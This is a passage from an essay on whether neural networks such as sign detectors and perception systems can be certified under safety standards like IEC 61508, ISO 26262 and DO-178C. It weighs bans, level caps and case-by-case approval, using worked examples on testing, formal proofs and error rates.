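- Correctness: the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Acceptability: anything in the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

These three requirements don't mention code, coverage or traces, but a sign detector still has trouble meeting each of them. Nobody can completely define what a No Entry sign looks like in an image. The detector gives some wrong answers under foreseeable conditions, so it is correct only if the definition allows a rate of error. If it has learned to rely on the painted line beside the sign, its developer has to discover this before judging whether the effect is acceptable. Requiring results instead of particular methods removes the rules that make no sense for a network,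 but these difficulties remain.

It also makes the assessor's job harder. Tambon and colleagues note that the properties have no clear checklist, and in 2021 they saw no sign of wide adoption. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) builds three arguments on the properties and finds that they have some elements in common but use different strategies for different technologies and applications. An assessor who has approved one such argument may therefore have to start almost from scratch with the next.

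### What IEC 61508 recommends against

Some readers think that IEC 61508 settles whether unmet requirements should disqualify a network. The chip maker Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. Lundteigen's university course text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* says that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

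The entry behind the blog post is much narrower. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it belongs to a table of software architecture techniques. Nearby entries include fault detection, error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation and graceful degradation. These techniques all concern what a system does when something in it has gone wrong. The entry would cover, for example, an AI program that decides how a furnace controller should compensate for a failed thermometer. A network that detects signs in images from a working camera is not correcting a fault, so the entry does not cover it.

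Even for fault correction, "not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains that it means strong advice against a technique, and that a developer who uses the technique anyway should justify the choice. Analog Devices also quotes a more favourable passage from Part 7 of the standard, according to which AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

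Even without a ban, software in a safety function still has to satisfy the rest of the standard, and Lundteigen has a better argument there. IEC 61508 names properties that its techniques should bring about, and Lundteigen picks out four that are hard to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. For example, the specification of a trained component is mostly implicit in its data, so nobody can review it as they would a written one. This serious objection supports premises 2 and 3, but it doesn't give assessors a prohibition they could simply apply.

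The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), goes through the standard's software techniques one by one. It marks the entry on fault correction as under review. It lists nine of the ten techniques for testing software modules as applicable to AI. Its only reservation is about formal verification, which it describes as hardly possible for a whole AI system.

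The report uses "applicable" generously here. It also applies the word to structural coverage, while conceding that coverage is less expressive for a model than for traditional code. Its verdict that stateless design is inappropriate for AI seems too harsh, since a frozen image classifier that keeps nothing from one image to the next is stateless. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a technique still serves its purpose when applied to a network, as well as whether it can be applied at all.

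### Counting the techniques that do not carry over

Salay and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure the mismatch for cars. Part 6 of ISO 26262 specifies 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only within units and connect the units with ordinary code, then sorted the 34 into three groups:

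- Some carry over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Testing values at the edges of a range is one. Fault injection also works, since an engineer can break connections in a network or change its weights at random.
- Others need adapting. In a walk-through, a programmer explains the code to colleagues step by step, which is no use for a list of weights.
- About 40% do not apply at all, because they are about code. The rule on variable names is in this group.

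That 40% is a share of techniques, so it doesn't measure how much safety evidence a network lacks. A rule about names counts as much as one that might expose a fatal error. A technique that doesn't apply to a network is also different from one that the network fails. Salay and colleagues point out that the standard is biased towards languages such as C and makes it difficult to accept mature alternatives such as functional programming. Few engineers would call functional programming unsafe for that reason.

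More worryingly, they also found that many of the techniques that carry over are highly recommended mostly at the lower ASILs. The existing rules therefore help least where a failure would do the most harm. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted every requirement in Part 6 to supervised learning and proposed new ones where it found gaps. It still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy".

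### What a frozen network fails

Premise 2 can look stronger than it is because, as The Air Current notes, people sometimes use "deterministic" to mean just conventional software, as opposed to machine learning. In that sense a network fails by definition, and an assessor learns nothing from the failure. Under the definitions used so far, a network meets some requirements, fails others, and meets a few emptily, which means that it complies with the wording but the requirement no longer serves its purpose.

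| Requirement | Its job in conventional software | Result for a frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Makes test results repeatable | Met, on fixed hardware and software |
| Constant behaviour | Keeps the evidence true of the product in service | Met |
| Limits on time and memory | Show that the program finishes in time | Met on predictable processors, but hard to show on GPUs |
| Hazard analysis | Finds possible harm and sets the level | Met, if engineers include wrong outputs from working parts |
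| Traces from high-level requirements to tests | Show that nobody forgot a requirement | Met |
| Coding standards | Help reviewers see mistakes | Met emptily |
| Structural coverage | Exposes missing tests and unwanted code | Met emptily |
| Traces from low-level requirements to code | Expose functions that nobody asked for | Failed for the weights |
| Analysis of all distinct behaviours | Predicts the response to untested inputs | Failed, except for stated properties of some networks |

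Cheng and colleagues would classify coverage differently. They argue that the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, is either trivial or almost impossible to achieve for a network, depending on its activation function. A smooth function such as the arctangent has no branches, so one test is enough, but a ReLU has a branch, and they argue that the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

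But this coverage measure only requires the tests to take each branch at least once, not every combination of branches. If a programmer wrote each of 300 ReLUs as its own if-statement, the tests would only have to switch each unit on at least once and off at least once, and a modest set of images could probably do that for most units. Meeting the requirement therefore shows little about the detector with either function. It is also odd that replacing a smooth curve with two straight lines should change the amount of testing, when it need not affect how well the detector recognises signs.

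At Level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor low-level traces, so premise 2 is false there. At higher levels it is true, but for fewer requirements than critics often suggest. The four requirements that a network fails, or meets only in form, all help engineers find out how a program will behave on untested inputs, including any behavior they didn't intend. Premise 3 is plausible only if nothing else can do this for a network.

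### The case against substitutes

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical computer systems, make the best case for premise 3. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) sets out the classical principles, and *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) gives a shorter version. Bloomfield and Rushby's central point is that "testing is not enough", because engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but they have to treat machine-learning components as "untrusted black boxes".

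This is consistent with the arithmetic of testing, which shows that most of the confidence in a very low failure rate must come from evidence other than tests. In conventional software, that evidence is largely people's understanding of the code. If nobody understands the network, a large part of the argument is missing, and longer testing cannot replace it.

Finding and repairing errors may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby say that training cannot remove all of a language model's faults because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects". The same could be true of a sign detector. Suppose it has 10,000 separate weaknesses, and an aircraft encounters each one once in 100 million signs. Together they cause an error about once in 10,000 signs, and repairing 100 of them reduces the error rate by only 1%. In a short conventional program with five bugs, repairing one can reduce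 the error rate much more.

Perception is the hardest case. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a vehicle needs an accurate model of its surroundings to choose safe actions, and that the model's accuracy "cannot be assured" when a learned perception system builds it.

They distinguish "safe AI", the attempt to make the component itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", in which other parts of the system check or guard it. They favour safe use and think safe AI usually provides "little credible assurance". Their argument therefore supports a ban on relying on an unguarded network, but they do not conclude that engineers should avoid networks altogether.

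Another difficulty, which they partly acknowledge, is that a guard for perception may itself need AI. They want such checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". If evidence about a network provides little assurance, it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate this for a checker that is also a network. The demonstration may be possible if the checker has an easier task, such as finding any solid object instead of identifying pedestrians, but that would mean evidence about a network can provide some assurance.

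### The case for conditional acceptance

Defenders can start with the word "equal" in premise 3. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US defence department's principles for AI, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do what it should without unacceptable risk. How much confidence is sufficient depends on what could go wrong. If a warning is allowed to fail once in 1,000 flight hours, testing can provide enough confidence without anyone having to understand the network's weights. The premise looks much stronger for a function that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, because no feasible test can show that it meets that limit.

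The framework's definition also has a weakness, because it makes assurance depend partly on whether the relevant stakeholders are confident. Uber's managers were presumably confident when they put test cars on the road in Tempe, where one killed a pedestrian. The grounds for confidence must be good, and someone other than the developer must be able to check them.

Defenders can also question why understanding matters. Engineers want to know how a program works mainly so that they can predict what it will do with inputs they have not tried. A proof can establish this without such understanding. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which a proof made a practical difference. They trained several networks of different sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres for a car on a motorway. Each network receives 84 numbers, including the car's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. The safety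 requirement was that a network should never suggest moving quickly to the left when another vehicle is there.

For five of the networks, a verification program found the highest leftward speed they could output in that situation. It was 0.47 metres per second in one network and 2.11 in another. At the higher speed, a car would cover the metre and a half to its neighbour in about 0.7 seconds. For the largest network, the program could not find the maximum, but in about three hours it proved that the speed would never exceed 3 metres per second. Structural coverage could not have distinguished these networks. With a limit of 1 metre per second, two of the five would have passed and three would have failed, so the proof can separate acceptable networks from unacceptable ones, as a requirement should.

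The proof was possible because the inputs were positions and speeds instead of camera images. Bensalem and colleagues are more pessimistic and say that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They propose instead to derive statistical guarantees for the component and then extend them to the whole system.

They also split a network's error rate into parts, which helps to show how much of the problem is due to the network:

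error rate = (e − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + e₂

Here e is the trained network's error rate, e₁ is the lowest rate any weights could achieve with the same design, and e₂ is the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. Suppose e is 1%, e₁ is 0.4% and e₂ is 0.1%. Better training could remove at most 0.6 percentage points, and a better design another 0.3. The remaining 0.1 might arise because one image in 500 is so dark that even the best possible guess is wrong half the time. Conventional code would do no better on those images, so if the safety target is below 0.1%, the authority should reject the camera rather than ban networks.

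Salay and colleagues defend networks on similar grounds. A complete specification of pedestrian recognition may be impossible, because people learn such categories partly from examples. They would divide the requirements in two rather than "disqualifying this class of functionality". The standard could require conventional code for functions that engineers can specify fully. For other functions, it should allow machine learning and require whatever partial specification is possible. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, the software can discard any detection taller than that.

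For the most dangerous functions, those with a high ASIL, they think better training data alone are unlikely ever to reduce the error rate far enough, so they would require fault tolerance, such as redundant recognisers or a limit on the actions the network may choose. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The two sides disagree mostly about whether evidence about the network itself is worth much, and less about whether a network should be trusted alone with people's lives.

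Many detailed proposals avoid the disagreement by starting with minor functions. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), for instance, combines manual and automated checks of the data, the model, its resilience and its usability, but only for systems of low criticality. Such work is good evidence against a general ban, but it provides almost no evidence against a ban limited to higher levels of criticality.

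### Safer than what?

Another argument for networks does not address the three premises. An imperfect network may still be safer than a tired human or no protection at all, in which case more people would die if it were banned. Whether this argument works depends on what the network is compared with.

The case for allowing a network that doesn't meet the requirements is strongest when the network only adds a warning. Suppose a crew overlooks one No Entry sign in 10,000, and a detector warns them of 90% of the signs they overlook. The rate of missed signs falls to one in 100,000. The evidence that the detector works can be fairly weak, because the crew still does everything it did before.

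The main danger, as with drivers, is that the crew becomes complacent. Salay and colleagues want ISO 26262 to define hazards more broadly, so that the analysis includes such harm even when no part has malfunctioned. The effect is easy to include in the calculation. If the crew overlooks k times as many signs as before, and the detector misses a share m of those, the warning still helps as long as

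k · m < 1

With m at 0.1, the crew could become almost ten times as careless before the warning did more harm than good. But if the signs that crews overlook are also hard for a camera to see, m might be 0.5, and the warning would do more harm than good once the crew became more than twice as careless. False alarms make things worse. The argument still succeeds if the developer measures both m and how much more careless the crew becomes, which is feasible in a simulator.

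It fails when a network replaces a function that already has good evidence. Lundteigen uses the example of software that shuts down a reactor when the pressure is too high. A programmer can write this in a line or two, and a colleague can check it in a minute. Suppose this shutdown function fails once in 5,000 demands, mostly because of the valve or the sensor. A developer offers a network that predicts dangerous pressure from twenty measurements and fails once in 1,000. The relevant comparison is with the function the network would replace, and the network is five times worse. This is so even though the network is fifty times better than an operator watching the gauges, who would fail once in 20.

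Now suppose the developer claims that the network fails only once in 50,000 demands. If so, the replacement would be an improvement. But demonstrating it with tests alone would take about 150,000 demands without a failure, and a plant may go years without a real demand. Simulations could supply them, but the evidence would then depend on how accurate the simulation is. It is better to keep the old function and let the network trigger a shutdown as well. A network that misses a dangerous pressure then does no harm, though its false alarms will shut the plant down unnecessarily.

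A driverless car falls between these cases, because it replaces a human who was never certified to any software standard. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States. By the earlier rule, about 240 million representative miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse. A thousand cars each driving 60,000 miles a year would need four years, which is feasible, though slow, unlike a test for one failure in a billion hours. The national average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so matching it is a modest achievement. Any retraining during those four years also weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

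Defenders sometimes add that authorities license human pilots without tracing anything through their brains. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks traceability is valuable for its own sake. But an examiner has good reasons to extrapolate from a short test of a person. Someone who can read a sign in sunlight can usually read it with a sticker on it, and we know from centuries of experience how people fail. We have no comparable experience with networks, which can fail because of changes no person would notice. Human errors also vary from one pilot to the next, whereas a fleet may share a single network. If an airport introduces a new design of sign that the network cannot read, every aircraft in the fleet will make the same mistake.

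### A ban, a cap or a judgement

Critics of networks can draw three different conclusions, and the premises do not support them equally well.

A general ban would be justified only if the premises held at every level. They do not, because Level D has few requirements that a network cannot meet, and tests alone can support the modest targets set for minor functions. A ban would also stop developers from adding warnings that make people safer.

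A ban above a set level, such as the draft aviation standard's limit of DAL C, has much better support. It is simple to enforce and hard for an applicant to argue away. Its weakness is that the level depends only on how bad a failure would be, not on how well engineers can specify and check the function. A cap therefore treats a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs and a proof for the whole range the same as a network that searches camera images for other aircraft, even though the first is much easier to specify and check.

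Case-by-case judgement can take account of such differences. Bloomfield and Rushby also want regulation to focus on "the deployed system and its application context" instead of the model alone, which is difficult without looking at individual cases. However, two assessors may reach different decisions on the same evidence, and a developer with a persuasive argument may get approval that a more cautious developer does not. Without a checklist, outsiders also find it harder to tell whether an authority has been too lenient.

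IEC 61508's grade "not recommended" suggests a reasonable compromise. Above a set level, authorities could refuse networks by default but let an applicant try to justify an exception. For each requirement that the network fails, or meets without achieving its purpose, the applicant would have to identify that purpose and show what achieves it instead. For the collision-avoidance network, this might be a proof, together with evidence that the proof holds for the program on board. For an unguarded network that looks for aircraft in camera images, nobody yet has a good answer at the strictest levels, so the refusal would stand.
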